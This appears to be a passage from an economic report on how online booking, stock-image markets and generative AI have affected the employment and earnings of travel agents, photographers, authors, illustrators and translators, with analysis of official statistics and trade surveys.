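Industry revenue is an even poorer measure of agents' pay when software does the selling. Suppose an agency earns $300,000 a year in commissions and fees and pays $180,000 of it to four agents. An online agency then wins all its customers, earns the same $300,000 from them, spends part of it on programmers and advertising, and keeps the rest as profit. Industry revenue is unchanged, but the four agents have lost the $180,000 they earned from these customers.

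Online agencies employ some people to help customers. Between 2007 and 2023, the number of employed agents fell by more than half in New York State but rose by 62 percent in Washington State. By 2023 the Seattle area had more agents than any other US city. Expedia has its headquarters there and may account for some of these jobs, but so do several cruise businesses, and the Bureau doesn't publish the names of employers. Agents in Seattle earned $57,630 on average, compared with $40,550 in Orlando.

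Networks and host agencies also complicate the statistics. A network such as Virtuoso, which had nearly 12,000 advisers in about 400 agencies worldwide in 2016, helps its members attract clients and win benefits from hotels and cruise lines. A host agency lends independent advisers its accreditation, supplier contracts and bookkeeping in return for part of their commissions. If a cruise line pays a $1,200 commission on a booking and the host keeps 20 percent, the adviser receives $960, which must cover marketing, insurance and travel. The employer survey omits both the job and the commission because the adviser is self-employed.

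People in the trade think this omission makes the official count much too low. After the Bureau put the number of agents at 74,100 in 2014, the trade journalist Shillinglaw replied in *Travel Agents* that independent contractors probably made up the majority and that the true total was well above 100,000, even without part-timers. Most agency executives he spoke to agreed. By contrast, the Bureau's current estimate is 61,500 jobs in 2025, with only 12 percent, or about 7,400, held by self-employed people.

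Data USA's *Travel agents*, which republishes a household survey, gives a workforce of just 58,259 in 2024, down 7 percent from 2014, even though such a survey ought to include the missing advisers. The advisers it misses probably book trips alongside a main job in another field. There may be a great many of them, but they are unlikely to earn a full salary from booking trips.

Income from independent work has surely offset some of the fall in the wage bill, but it is very unlikely to have offset all of it. Even if the official figures omit 50,000 independent advisers in 2025 and there were none in 2000, which is a generous assumption, each would need to earn about $63,000 a year after expenses to make up the lost $3.16 billion. That is more than the average employed agent earns.

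### AI trip planning and the outlook for jobs

The latest reports of a revival also depend partly on which source is used. The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business* cites a LinkedIn count in which the number of travel agents rose 63 percent between 2024 and 2025. No official series has a comparable increase. The employer survey's count fell by 5 percent between May 2023 and May 2025, a change small enough to be sampling error. LinkedIn profiles are free and may describe side businesses, so the rise could reflect many new part-time advisers, who would increase total pay much less than they increase the number of agents.

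Some of the revival was a recovery from the pandemic. *How online booking has changed the travel agent landscape* (2023), published by the business travel company Perk, uses the Bureau's data to put the fall in jobs between 2000 and 2021 at about 70 percent. Employment then rose to 58,250 by 2023, well above its 2021 level but still below that of 2011.

Agents now disagree about which customers they will keep as AI gets better at planning trips. In *Is A.I. Pushing Travel Advisors More Toward Luxury?* (November 2026), Saltzman asked two agency owners whether only expensive travel would still need a person, and both thought not. One, Julia Reviczky, has a group of clients on fixed incomes who take the cheapest trips available in their motorhomes. Their organiser could probably do the research with AI but prefers to have someone else do it and give talks to the group in person. The other owner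 thought a colleague could still build a business around young families on a budget. These are plausible examples of the demand for human company that Imas and Ozimek describe, but they come from two people who sell the service, and neither shows how much such clients pay.

Travel Market Report's *AI Won't Automate Travel Advisors* warns that AI could hurt travel agents indirectly, by putting their clients out of work. Managers, analysts and other professionals pay for much of the holiday travel that agents arrange. If many of them lost their jobs, agents who had moved towards expensive trips to escape automation might suffer most. This is a forecast about white-collar employment rather than a finding about travel sales.

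The effect on agents' pay will also depend on which of their tasks AI takes over. The Bureau expects AI to help with administration and marketing, which would leave agents more time for advice. It also expects travellers to use AI to research and book their own trips. The booking sites of the 1990s gave customers access to fares but left them to choose a route, compare hotels and put together an itinerary. If AI does that planning well, it will take over the part of the agent's job that had kept its value.

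The Bureau projects that these influences will roughly cancel out between 2025 and 2035, with travel agent jobs going from 61,500 to 61,700 while total US employment grows 3 percent. Its previous projection, for 2024 to 2034, was slightly higher, at 2 percent growth in travel agent jobs, according to Wagedex's *Travel Agents*, which republishes official data. The Bureau also expects about 5,900 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who retire or change occupation.

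Its record on travel agents is reasonably accurate. It projected a 12 percent fall from 74,100 jobs in 2014 to about 65,400 in 2024, and the 2025 figure was 61,500, despite a pandemic that the forecast had not included. Job projections don't cover pay, but if employment stays flat and mean real pay grows as slowly as it has since 2000, employed agents' total wages will be about $3.1 billion in 2035, still half of what they were in 2000.

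## Prices, employment and pay in photography

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 145,000 photographers' jobs in the United States in 2025, slightly more than it had counted two decades earlier, even though pictures had become cheap. By contrast, the number of employed travel agents has fallen by more than half since 2000. Self-employed people hold 67 percent of photographers' jobs. The Bureau's wage survey doesn't include them, so the usual figures on photographers' pay cover only a third of the occupation.

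### Cameras, phones and image libraries

Digital cameras mainly lowered photographers' own costs. Every shot on film cost money, and colour film needed expensive equipment to develop, so photographers often sent it to a laboratory. By 2006 most professionals had switched to digital, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics careers guide *Photographers*. The guide warned that falling equipment prices also made it easier for newcomers to enter the profession.

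Phones let customers take their own photographs. A restaurant owner who photographs the menu with a phone doesn't hire a photographer, so the sale is lost but no lower price is recorded.

Online image libraries can sell one picture any number of times. This is scale-related technical change, as recording was for singers. In Rosen's theory, superstars emerge only when customers won't readily accept a substitute. A company that wants a picture of two people shaking hands can choose among thousands, so competition between similar pictures holds down the price of even a very good one.

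### The price of a stock image

A company that needs a picture can hire a photographer or license an existing one from a stock agency, which pays the photographer a share of the fee. *Stock Photography's Historic Earnings Decline For Creators* (Pickerell, 2020) traced these fees over three decades. In 1989, a picture for a full-page advertisement with a circulation of 100,000 to 250,000 typically cost $990, and a quarter-page picture in the smallest magazines cost $200. Photographers usually received half of the fee.

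These were rights-managed licences, whose price depends on how the customer uses the picture. By 2001 fees had risen 10 to 15 percent, while consumer prices had risen about 43 percent. The real price of a licence had therefore fallen by about a fifth before the cheapest online libraries had much effect.

Royalty-free licences, which let a customer use a picture repeatedly for almost any purpose, began on CDs in the early 1990s. A disc of 300 images sold for about $300. Printing and posting catalogues was expensive, so producers paid photographers only 20 percent, or 20 cents per image for each disc sold. Online search later made catalogues unnecessary, but agencies kept the photographer's share at 20 percent. Photographers still earned far more per sale than from discs, because a single image online often cost nearly as much as a whole disc had.

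Microstock sites cut prices much further. They grew out of graphic designers sharing their own pictures online, which sites such as iStockphoto and Shutterstock turned into a business with very low fees. Early on, these sites paid contributors less than 50 cents per download.

| | Customer's price | Photographer's share | Photographer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-page advertisement, 1989 | $990 | 50% | $495 |
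| Small magazine picture, 1989 | $200 | 50% | $100 |
| Getty Images, average rights-managed licence, 2006 | $536 | 50% | $268 |
| Getty Images, average royalty-free licence, 2006 | $292 | 20% | $58 |
| One large Getty supplier's average, 2020 | $21 | 20% | $4.21 |
| iStockphoto subscription download, 2014 | Part of a flat fee | Varies with use | From $0.28 |

The 2020 figure comes from one photographer's records, so it isn't strictly comparable with Getty's averages for 2006. Still, a photographer who receives $4.21 per licence must sell 64 licences to earn what one rights-managed sale paid in 2006. Most of the fall came from lower prices, since even at the old 50 percent share the photographer in 2020 would have received $10.53 per image.

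Under subscriptions, a picture's price no longer depended on its use. Reagan (2014), in *iStockphoto Lauches New Subscription Model, Pays Contributors as Little as 28 Cents*, reported that Shutterstock offered 25 downloads a day for $249 a month, and expected iStockphoto to charge about the same. A customer who downloaded the full 750 images in a month would pay 33 cents for each, and royalties of 28 cents would take most of the fee. A customer who downloaded 100 would pay $2.49 for each, and the same royalty would be 11 percent of the price. The site therefore keeps more of the fee when subscribers download less than their limit.

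Getty made similar deals with large customers, who paid a fixed annual sum and took as many pictures as they needed. Pickerell explains that Getty had little reason to care how low the price per picture fell, because the pictures cost it nothing and the customer's total payment was guaranteed. One photographer's records included licence fees of 11 cents.

### New customers and lost sales

Some microstock customers had never been able to afford traditional stock photos. In CreativePro's *Microstock Photo Agencies*, a designer wrote that it was hard to convince non-profits and small businesses that a $200 image would improve a brochure. Sales to such customers took little work away from professional photographers.

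Heller argued that microstock didn't hurt traditional agencies, because most buyers either hadn't heard of the cheaper sites or didn't think the saving was worth the trouble. Prices at Getty, the largest agency, fitted this view for a while. Getty tried to keep its fees at 2006 levels, but customers left, particularly after the financial crisis, and it began cutting prices in 2013 or 2014.

Pickerell's estimates suggest that sales didn't grow enough to make up for lower prices. Getty licensed 1.66 million images from its main collection in 2006 and perhaps 4.5 million in 2017. The average price fell from $382 to about $62, so customers bought 2.7 times as many images but spent less than half as much. Pickerell himself gives a 2017 average of $29, which doesn't match the breakdown of sales in the same article. Both estimates rely on the records of a few photographers, and neither includes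 spending on microstock.

Photographers lost proportionally more than Getty did. At the royalty rates in the table, they received about $225 million of the $634 million that customers paid for the main collection in 2006, or 35 percent. Pickerell believed that revenue had fallen below $280 million by 2020. At a 20 percent royalty, photographers would have received at most $56 million of that, 75 percent less than in 2006, while the part that Getty kept would have fallen by 45 percent. The collection had also grown from 1.8 million to 29.4 million images, so revenue per image fell from $360 to less than $10.

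Most of the long-standing Getty photographers Pickerell had spoken to were earning a tenth or less of what they had earned in 2006. These professionals had built their businesses on the old prices, and some newcomers felt differently. One of them, who wrote O'Reilly's *How to Make Dollars from Cents*, reached about $750 a month from five microstock sites after two years of part-time work. That is a useful second income but only $9,000 a year, and someone who writes a guide to microstock has probably done better than most.

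### What employed photographers earn

The median employed photographer earned $21.47 an hour in May 2025, 12 percent less than the median of $24.51 for all workers. Photographers were already badly paid before digital cameras became common, so this gap doesn't show that technology made them poorer. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Artist Employment in 2000* (2001) lists their 1998 median of $20,940 a year among the lowest for any artistic occupation. Their median hourly pay was $10.01 in 1999 and $11.08 in 2001, so in 2000 it was probably about a sixth below the overall median of roughly $12.60.

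The table below uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, the 2001 edition, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008*, and the Bureau's estimates for 2019 and 2020. Pay and wage bills are in 2025 dollars. The 2025 headcount includes only the third of photographers' jobs that aren't self-employed, and mean pay for that year is a rough estimate from the published pay distribution.

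| | Employed photographers | Median hourly pay | Mean annual pay | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 66,070 | $19.35 | $49,700 | $3.28 billion |
| 2001 | 61,250 | $20.14 | $50,800 | $3.11 billion |
| 2008 | 61,670 | $21.16 | $53,300 | $3.29 billion |
| 2019 | 50,620 | $21.97 | $57,200 | $2.90 billion |
| 2020 | 41,600 | $24.70 | $62,600 | $2.60 billion |
| 2025 | about 48,000 | $21.47 | about $55,000 | about $2.6 billion |

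Between 2001 and 2025, the median pay of employed photographers rose about 7 percent in real terms, while their number fell by 22 percent and their wage bill by about 15 percent. Travel agents' median pay rose by a similar amount, but their wage bill fell by half.

The timing suggests that digital cameras alone did little harm to employees. Most photographers had switched by 2006, yet the wage bill was as high in 2008 as in 1999. It fell later, as smartphones spread, newspapers cut staff and a deep recession hit. These changes overlapped too much to separate their effects using national totals.

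In 2020 the number of employed photographers was 18 percent lower than a year earlier, and median pay was 12 percent higher after inflation. The median probably rose because badly paid jobs disappeared rather than because individual photographers were paid more. By 2025 some jobs had returned and the median had dropped back.

There is no sign of a superstar effect among employed photographers. In 2002, the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $12.60 an hour in 2025 dollars and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $42.96, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. The 2025 thresholds, republished in O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, are $14.82 and $44.14. After inflation, pay rose 18 percent at the bottom and 3 percent at the top. However, this survey would miss most famous photographers because they usually work for themselves.

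### The self-employed majority

Photography didn't lose workers the way travel agencies did, partly because it is so easy to enter. Suppose a city's customers spend $2 million a year on 50 full-time photographers, who earn $40,000 each, and spending then falls to $1.5 million. If 13 photographers leave, the other 37 can still earn about $40,000. But if 25 stay and earn $36,000 each, and 60 part-timers split the remaining $600,000 equally, the city has 85 photographers with a median income of $10,000. Total income falls by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the loss appears as low pay instead of lost jobs.

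The national job counts look more like the second case. Photographers held 129,000 jobs in 2004 (according to a copy of the Bureau's careers guide on Edinformatics), 122,000 in 2006 and 139,500 in 2010. The self-employed share rose from 63 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2025, which implies about 9,000 more self-employed photographers and 4,000 fewer employees.

The Bureau expects this to continue. It projects that photographers' jobs will fall 1 percent by 2035, to 144,000, while total US employment grows 3 percent. It expects self-employment to grow as more amateurs start charging for their work, so the number of photographers working as employees would fall by more than the total number of photographers' jobs.

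Household surveys include the self-employed, but they do not show a clear trend. The National Endowment for the Arts reported 148,000 people whose main job was photography in 2000, plus 27,000 who did it as a second job. The number with photography as their main job had been 132,000 in 1997 and 166,000 in 1999, so any measured change depends heavily on the starting year. Data USA gives a workforce of 117,868 in 2024, up 19 percent from 99,342 in 2014. That is fewer than in 2000, but the figures appear to come from different surveys. FRED's series for men employed full time as photographers is too erratic to show a clear trend, falling from 52,000 in 2024 to 31,000 in 2025.

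Earnings are even harder to trace. According to the Bureau's 2006 careers guide, self-employed photographers tended to earn less than salaried ones, fewer of whom worked part time, and freelancers also had to buy their own equipment. Data USA gives photographers' average wage as $47,610, 32 percent below the national average of $69,878. In the employer survey, photographers' average is only about a fifth below the national one, which fits the Bureau's description of salaried photographers as better paid. But a wage figure may leave out business profits, and Data USA's workforce comparison goes back only to 2014. The National Endowment took its pay figures from the employer survey, so they don't provide the missing earlier baseline.

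Because of this gap in the data, photographers' total labour income could have risen since 2000 even though the payroll wage bill fell, or it could have fallen much further. About 97,000 photographers are self-employed, and if they averaged just $27,000 a year, they would together earn as much as all the employed ones.

### Which photographers kept their work

The table applies the Bureau's percentages to its job counts for 2010 and 2025. The percentages are rounded and the industry categories changed slightly, so the smaller numbers are approximate.

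| | Jobs, 2010 | Jobs, 2025 | Median hourly pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing and broadcasting | 8,400 | 5,800 | $30.04 |
| Photographic services, including portrait studios | 33,500 | 24,700 | $18.84 |
| Self-employed | 87,900 | 97,200 | Not collected |

News photographers lost some of the best-paid staff jobs in the occupation. Publishers and broadcasters employed about 10,700 photographers in 2002, and that number has since fallen by about 46 percent. Cheap cameras contributed, since newspapers could buy pictures from people who happened to witness an event, and companies increasingly hired freelancers instead of staff. But newspapers were also losing readers. Selling Stock reports that employment in newspaper publishing fell 41 percent, from about 400,000 to 235,000, by 2011, so many staff photographers would have lost their jobs even if cameras hadn't changed.

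Stock photographers faced the most direct competition, because a customer who licenses a picture of an office or a beach rarely cares when or where the photographer took it. The Bureau expects AI-generated images to replace some of this work too. Advertising photographers are in a stronger position when they shoot a particular product, since no library contains a picture of an unreleased shoe. The Bureau expects companies to still need them for this work. A brand that only wants an attractive background, however, can use a stock image.

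Portrait and wedding photographers keep paid work because they have to be present to take the pictures. A couple can't license existing photographs in place of pictures of their own wedding, and each photographer can attend only one wedding at a time. The Bureau expects demand for portraits to last because people will continue to want new ones.

Copies can't replace work that requires a photographer to be present, but the photographer still competes with other people who are there. Wedding guests have phones, and a hobbyist with a good camera can charge less than someone who needs a full-time income. Photographic services, which include portrait studios, lost about a quarter of their payroll jobs between 2010 and 2025 while self-employment grew, so some of the work may have moved from studio employees to freelancers. Median pay in photographic services is also more than a third lower than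 in publishing and broadcasting, so the work that survived doesn't necessarily pay well.

### The companies that sold the pictures

Image libraries grew fast when microstock was new. Getty paid $50 million for iStockphoto in February 2006, about eight times the site's estimated 2005 revenue, according to Selling Stock's *Stock Photography*. Shutterstock was then earning less than $2 million a year. When Getty and Shutterstock announced a merger in January 2025, they expected the combined business to be worth about $3.7 billion, including its debt.

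Getty abandoned its $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock in the summer of 2026. US regulators had cleared it, but Britain's CMA demanded a sale that Getty wouldn't accept (Dina, 2026, *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*). By then the two companies' shares were together worth less than $800 million (杨, 2026, *Getty Images 与 Shutterstock 合并计划告吹*). That figure excludes debt, so comparing it with $3.7 billion would exaggerate the decline. Even so, the low value shows that owning an image library didn't guarantee lasting profits.

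Customers probably gained most from cheaper stock images. By Pickerell's estimates, they spent over $350 million less on Getty's main collection in 2020 than in 2006, although some of that money went to microstock. Phone makers also earn money from cameras, but people buy phones for many reasons, so it isn't possible to say how much of a phone's price replaced a photographer's fee. Image-sharing platforms sell the attention of people who look at pictures that users mostly post for free.

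### Kodak and Instagram

In *Who Owns the Future?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made photography a symbol of lost middle-class work. In a passage that emptywheel (2013) quotes, he wrote that Kodak had once employed more than 140,000 people and been worth $28 billion. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. That is about $200,000 of company value per employee at Kodak and $77 million at Instagram. Lanier argued that the formal rewards of the new economy, such as wages and profits, were going to the owners of the largest computers.

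Critics objected to both the comparison and the conclusion. TechnoLlama's *How many people were employed in the taking of this picture?* called the comparison shallow and blamed Kodak's failure on poor management rather than the internet. *Who Owns the Future?*, a post on Princeton's CITP blog, argued that young people took risks in the dot-com boom because jobs had already become insecure. Cafe Hayek's *Means Are Not Ends* (2013) replied that jobs are only a means of producing things people want, so making those things with less labour is a gain.

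The comparison is a poor measure of lost jobs because Instagram replaced only part of what Kodak did. Kodak made film and cameras, and people now take pictures with phones that other companies' workers design and build. Most of Kodak's employees were also not photographers. The number of photographers' jobs in the United States rose from 122,000 to 139,500 between 2006 and 2010, shortly before Kodak went bankrupt.

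Lanier's point about who receives the money is harder to dismiss, because Cafe Hayek's argument covers the benefit to customers but not what happens to people who can no longer charge for their skill. The economist Bellemare (2013) doubted that technology causes lasting unemployment, citing thousands of years of evidence to the contrary, but shared Lanier's concern about people being pushed into informal work. Photography's shift towards self-employment is a milder version of that change, since freelancers usually have contracts and legal rights but no regular wage.

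Lanier also wanted people to receive small payments for what they contribute online. Techdirt's *Jaron Lanier's Ignorance Of History, Basic Economics And Efficiency Is Getting Ridiculous* (2013) ridiculed the idea. Microstock sites had already been making such payments for about a decade, which gave many amateurs some income. But at 25 or 28 cents a download, a photographer would need well over 100,000 downloads a year to earn the median pay of an employed photographer.

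## Earnings surveys of writers, illustrators and translators

Many writers, illustrators and translators are self-employed, so official pay figures miss much of what they earn. Organisations that represent these workers have tried to fill the gap with surveys. The oldest of these show authors' median earnings falling steeply well before generative AI was widely available. Newer surveys cover work lost to AI, and their results are harder to interpret than income figures.

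### British authors since 2006

The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) collects fees for British writers from uses outside their publishing contracts, such as photocopying. Since 2006 it has supported four surveys of writers' earnings by university researchers. *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022) reports the latest survey, which ALCS still relied on in *Our response to the Freelancer Champion appointments* (2026).

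The researchers focus on professional authors, defined as people who spend at least half their working time writing. The table gives these authors' median incomes in 2021 pounds. Writing income covers self-employed work, such as books and commissions, while personal income adds salaries and other earnings.

| Tax year | Authors reporting writing income | Writing income | Personal income | Household income |
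|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004/05 | 525 | £17,600 | £36,200 | £52,800 |
| 2012/13 | 630 | £12,500 | £30,600 | £56,600 |
| 2016/17 | 1,034 | £11,300 | £27,000 | £54,000 |
| 2019/20 | 516 | £8,200 | £24,600 | £50,200 |
| 2020/21 | 588 | £7,000 | £21,500 | £45,000 |

Median writing income fell 60 percent in 16 years, and nearly half of that fall had happened by 2012/13. The pandemic lowered income in the last year, but it had already fallen 53 percent by 2019/20. These figures end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

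Median personal income fell 41 percent, so other work didn't make up for the loss. Household income fell only 15 percent, which suggests that partners' earnings protected many authors, as in Throsby's model, where artists depend partly on a spouse's pay.

Writing income is very unequal, but published estimates of the share going to top earners are hard to compare. In the 2014 survey, the top 5 percent of authors earned 42 percent of the total and the bottom half earned 7 percent, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Bottom 50 per cent of UK authors made less than £10,500*. In the 2018 survey, the top 10 percent earned about 70 percent, according to the European Writers' Council (2019). Thomas and colleagues put the top 10 percent's share at 47 percent in 2022, but their figure includes salaries from other jobs, while the 70 percent appears to cover writing income alone.

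The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything, gives a more consistent comparison. The coefficient for professional authors' writing income rose from 0.63 in 2004/05 to 0.69 in 2012/13 and has stayed between 0.69 and 0.72 since. Median income kept falling after inequality had largely stopped growing, so a larger share for star authors can't explain the later losses.

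### Lower pay or different authors

Each survey reached a different group of authors, which could explain part of the fall in median income. In 2022, 2,759 people replied, less than 5 percent of the roughly 60,000 invited. In 2018, 5,521 of 50,000 members responded at least partially, or about 11 percent. The steepest fall in median income coincided with a much lower response rate, and Thomas and colleagues advise caution when comparing the surveys.

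The share of professional authors who earned all their income from writing was 40 percent in the first survey. It was 11.5 percent in the second, in 2014, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Report finds authors are increasingly on the bread line*, then 28 percent in 2018 and 19 percent in 2022. So many authors are unlikely to have lost their livelihoods and then regained them within a few years. Differences in the samples or the questions are a more likely explanation.

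The definition of a professional author also depends on the share of working time a person spends writing rather than the number of hours. A retired teacher who writes for five hours a week and does no other work would qualify. In 2022, 31 percent of professional authors were 65 or older. If such part-time writers have become more common among respondents, median earnings would have fallen even if nobody's pay changed.

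The earnings of authors with no other income provide a partial check, because this group should exclude people with a salary or pension. The amounts are again in 2021 pounds.

| Professional authors with no other income | 2006 survey | 2018 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all professional authors | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| Median writing income | £38,400 | £30,200 | £16,000 |
| Mean writing income | £69,100 | £56,900 | £31,800 |

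The median income of authors who depended on writing fell 58 percent. If the group had shrunk only because its poorest members took second jobs, the median for the rest would have risen. The fall is therefore fairly good evidence that these authors lost income, though successful authors may also have become less willing to respond.

The mean fell by 54 percent, nearly as much as the median, whereas in the superstar model large gains at the top hold up the mean while the median falls. But the 2022 group probably had only a little over 100 members, so it could easily have missed the country's few bestselling authors.

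Authors' total income from writing probably fell too. ALCS had about 17 percent more members in 2022 than in 2018, enough to offset a 14 percent fall in mean earnings. But the share of professional authors who earned more than half of their income from writing dropped from 65 to 35 percent, and mean earnings in that group fell by 33 percent.

### American authors

The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, has published similar surveys. Full-time authors' median income from books and related work, such as teaching and speaking, fell from $25,000 in 2009 to $20,300 in 2017, according to Publishers Weekly's *Breaking Down Financial Woes for Writers* (2019). The Guild put it at $20,000 in 2022, with a median of $10,000 from books alone. In 2022 dollars, the three totals are about $34,100, $24,200 and $20,000, a fall of about 41 percent, most of it before 2017.

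*The Authors Guild's 2018 Author Income Survey* (European Writers' Council, 2019) also reports a better-known figure for full-time and part-time authors combined. Their median income was $6,080 in 2017, down 42 percent from 2009. But that median included many newcomers. Among authors who had been publishing since 2013, the median rose from $6,250 in 2013 to $8,170 in 2017.

The 42 percent fall implies a median of about $10,500 in 2009. Including the newer authors lowered the 2017 median by about $2,100, nearly half of the $4,400 fall. The experienced authors' median income from books still fell from $3,900 to $3,100 in four years, but they made up for it with other work.

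The people surveyed also changed considerably. The Guild's 2015 survey covered 1,674 of its own members, 89 percent of them over 50, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Guild Survey Reveals Majority of Authors Earn Below Poverty Line*. The 2023 survey had 5,699 respondents, according to the Society of Children's Book Writers and Illustrators (SCBWI, 2023). Slides from the Authors Guild (2023) show that many came through other organisations, including IngramSpark and Draft2Digital, which both serve self-publishers. Comparing all respondents in 2015 and 2023 would therefore provide little evidence of how any particular author had fared.

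Established authors did somewhat better in the later years. SCBWI reports that full-time authors who had published a book by 2018 earned a median of $23,329 in 2022, 21 percent more than four years earlier. Prices rose about 17 percent over that period, so the real gain was small unless the Authors Guild had already adjusted the figures for inflation.

Among full-time authors with traditional publishers, those who first published in 2019 or later earned $18,000 in 2022, compared with $15,000 for established authors, according to Publishers Weekly's *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (2023).

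Self-published authors' income doubled between 2013 and 2017, but they still earned 58 percent less than traditionally published authors, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Guild Report Finds More Declines in Author Earnings*. The top self-published authors had a median income of $154,000, compared with $305,000 for their traditionally published counterparts.

### Causes before generative AI

Authors' groups blame much of the earlier fall in earnings on digital books and publishers' terms. The Authors Guild argued that publishers paid authors too little by insisting on a 25 percent royalty for e-books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Behind the Authors Guild's New Proactive Approach* (2015). If a publisher receives $7 for an e-book, that royalty gives the author $1.75. If competition cuts the publisher's receipts to $5 a copy, the author gets $1.25 and has to sell 40 percent more copies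 to earn the same.

Mary Rasenberger, executive director of the Authors Guild, said its 2015 survey proved the link between e-book royalties and falling incomes. An income survey can't establish that on its own, because several other things changed at the same time. Rasenberger also pointed to piracy, mergers between publishers, the rise of Amazon and the closure of bookshops. More recently, the Guild has blamed readers' shift from buying books to using libraries and subscriptions. It cites a survey of digital audiobook listeners in which libraries supplied 37 percent of the books, slightly more than purchases and paid subscriptions combined.

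In Britain, the share of authors who had signed a buy-out contract, which typically pays a single fee with no later royalties, rose from 25 percent in the 2018 survey to 32 percent in the 2022 survey. Nearly half of all authors had never received an advance, the payment a publisher makes before a book earns any royalties. *Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2018* described authors' pay as falling while their industry boomed. If so, authors' share of publishing revenue must have shrunk, and weak demand for books can't be the main reason their pay fell.

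More part-time authors could also lower the median. In the United States, newcomers had a large effect on the 2017 figure. In Britain, however, people who spent at least half their working time writing made up 46 to 51 percent of respondents in every survey, so there was no sign of a surge in occasional writers. The fall in earnings among British authors with no other income also suggests that lower pay was an important cause. But the surveys can't separate the effects of lower prices, worse contracts and fewer sales.

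### Work lost to AI

The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed writers, illustrators and translators in January 2024. A third of translators and a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. Translators were also the most likely to use AI in their own work (37 percent). The ALCS series has no comparable record of translators' earnings, since only 32 of the 2022 respondents gave translation as their main writing occupation.

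*AI and the Future of Illustration*, a more recent British survey by the Association of Illustrators, had 549 respondents. In 2026, 46 percent said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (*AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会*, 2026). Thirty-one percent had faced pressure to lower their fees, and 27 percent had been asked to work faster. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the past year.

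Among surveyed illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much money they had lost, more than half put their loss over the past year at £2,500 or more. Forty percent put it at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. Even if each of them had lost only the minimum in their range, the average loss would have been about £3,400.

Some illustrators found work repairing AI-generated images. Thirty-six percent had been asked to copy, alter or redraw them, and *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comics artists were among those hired for such work. The reported losses may not include this replacement income. For example, an illustrator who lost a £5,000 commission but earned £4,000 from redrawing would be £1,000 worse off.

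Surveys elsewhere give very different figures. In Japan, about 12 percent of creative professionals told the Freelance League of Japan that AI had reduced their income over the past year, and 2.7 percent had lost more than half of it, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22 percent had lower income in a spring 2026 survey of about 300 visual creators by the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association. The second survey focused more narrowly on illustrators and designers, which may explain much of the difference.

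In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39 percent of novelists said that generative AI had already reduced their income. Some of the lost income came from other work that supported their novel writing, so the losses don't necessarily mean that readers were buying fewer novels. The survey also found that 85 percent expected AI to lower their income in future.

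### Who answers and what they count

People who have lost work to AI have a stronger reason to fill in a survey about it. Suppose 2,000 of a country's 10,000 illustrators have lost work. If 10 percent of them reply but only 4 percent of the others do, the survey will receive 200 replies from the first group and 320 from the second. Illustrators who have lost work will then make up 38 percent of the replies, almost double their 20 percent share of the profession.

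Low response rates make this a real possibility. The Society of Authors invited its 12,500 members and other authors to take part and received fewer than 800 replies, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024). The Association of Illustrators opened its 2026 questionnaire by listing harms that some illustrators were already seeing, including lower fees and shorter deadlines. This could have encouraged people with such experiences to continue and others to stop.

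The overall figure also depends on the mix of respondents. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the rest. The overall figure of 46 percent implies that about two-fifths of respondents were in the first group. If only a fifth had been, the same rates within each group would have produced about 41 percent overall.

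The rise from 32 to 46 percent is uncertain because the 2026 report drew on 549 new responses and a 2025 survey of about 5,000 people, and the two groups may have differed. The question also appears to cover any work an illustrator has ever lost to AI. If so, the figure would rise as more illustrators lost work for the first time, even if the number of commissions lost each year stayed the same.

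Other biases would make the losses look too small. Illustrators who have left the occupation may have lost the most, but they are unlikely to answer a trade association's survey. Clients who switch to AI also don't have to tell illustrators why the commissions stopped, so illustrators may miss some losses to AI, or blame AI for work that disappeared because of a weak economy. The association's report warns that creative budgets have long been under pressure.

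The sponsors also campaign on the issue. The Association of Illustrators told prospective respondents that it wanted evidence to show decision-makers, and the Authors Guild (2026) calls generative AI the leading issue in its advocacy. The Society of Authors and the Association of Illustrators belong to the coalition behind a report that called on the British government to protect creators from AI, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*. Campaigning affects which questions the organisations ask and which results they publicise, though it doesn't make the answers false.

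The share of illustrators who lost work also does not measure the change in median income. An illustrator who lost one £100 commission counts the same as one who lost most of their income. If 46 percent of illustrators lost £100 each, the median would hardly change, while losses of £10,000 each could lower it greatly. The estimates of money lost suggest that many losses were substantial, but measuring the change in the median would require each illustrator's total income before and after the losses.

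### Records beyond the surveys

Tax returns would avoid many of these problems, because they include people who ignore questionnaires and let researchers track those who change occupation. Insurance records have some of the same advantages, and Cuntz drew on German ones to find that creators' pay had kept up with that of other workers.

That 2018 result is hard to reconcile with the fall in British authors' earnings if writers are typical of creative workers. But Cuntz also included performers and other artists, who may have done better than writers, and measured pay relative to other workers rather than in real terms. The contrast is a reason not to assume that every creative occupation has had the same losses as authors, but it doesn't show that the author surveys are wrong.

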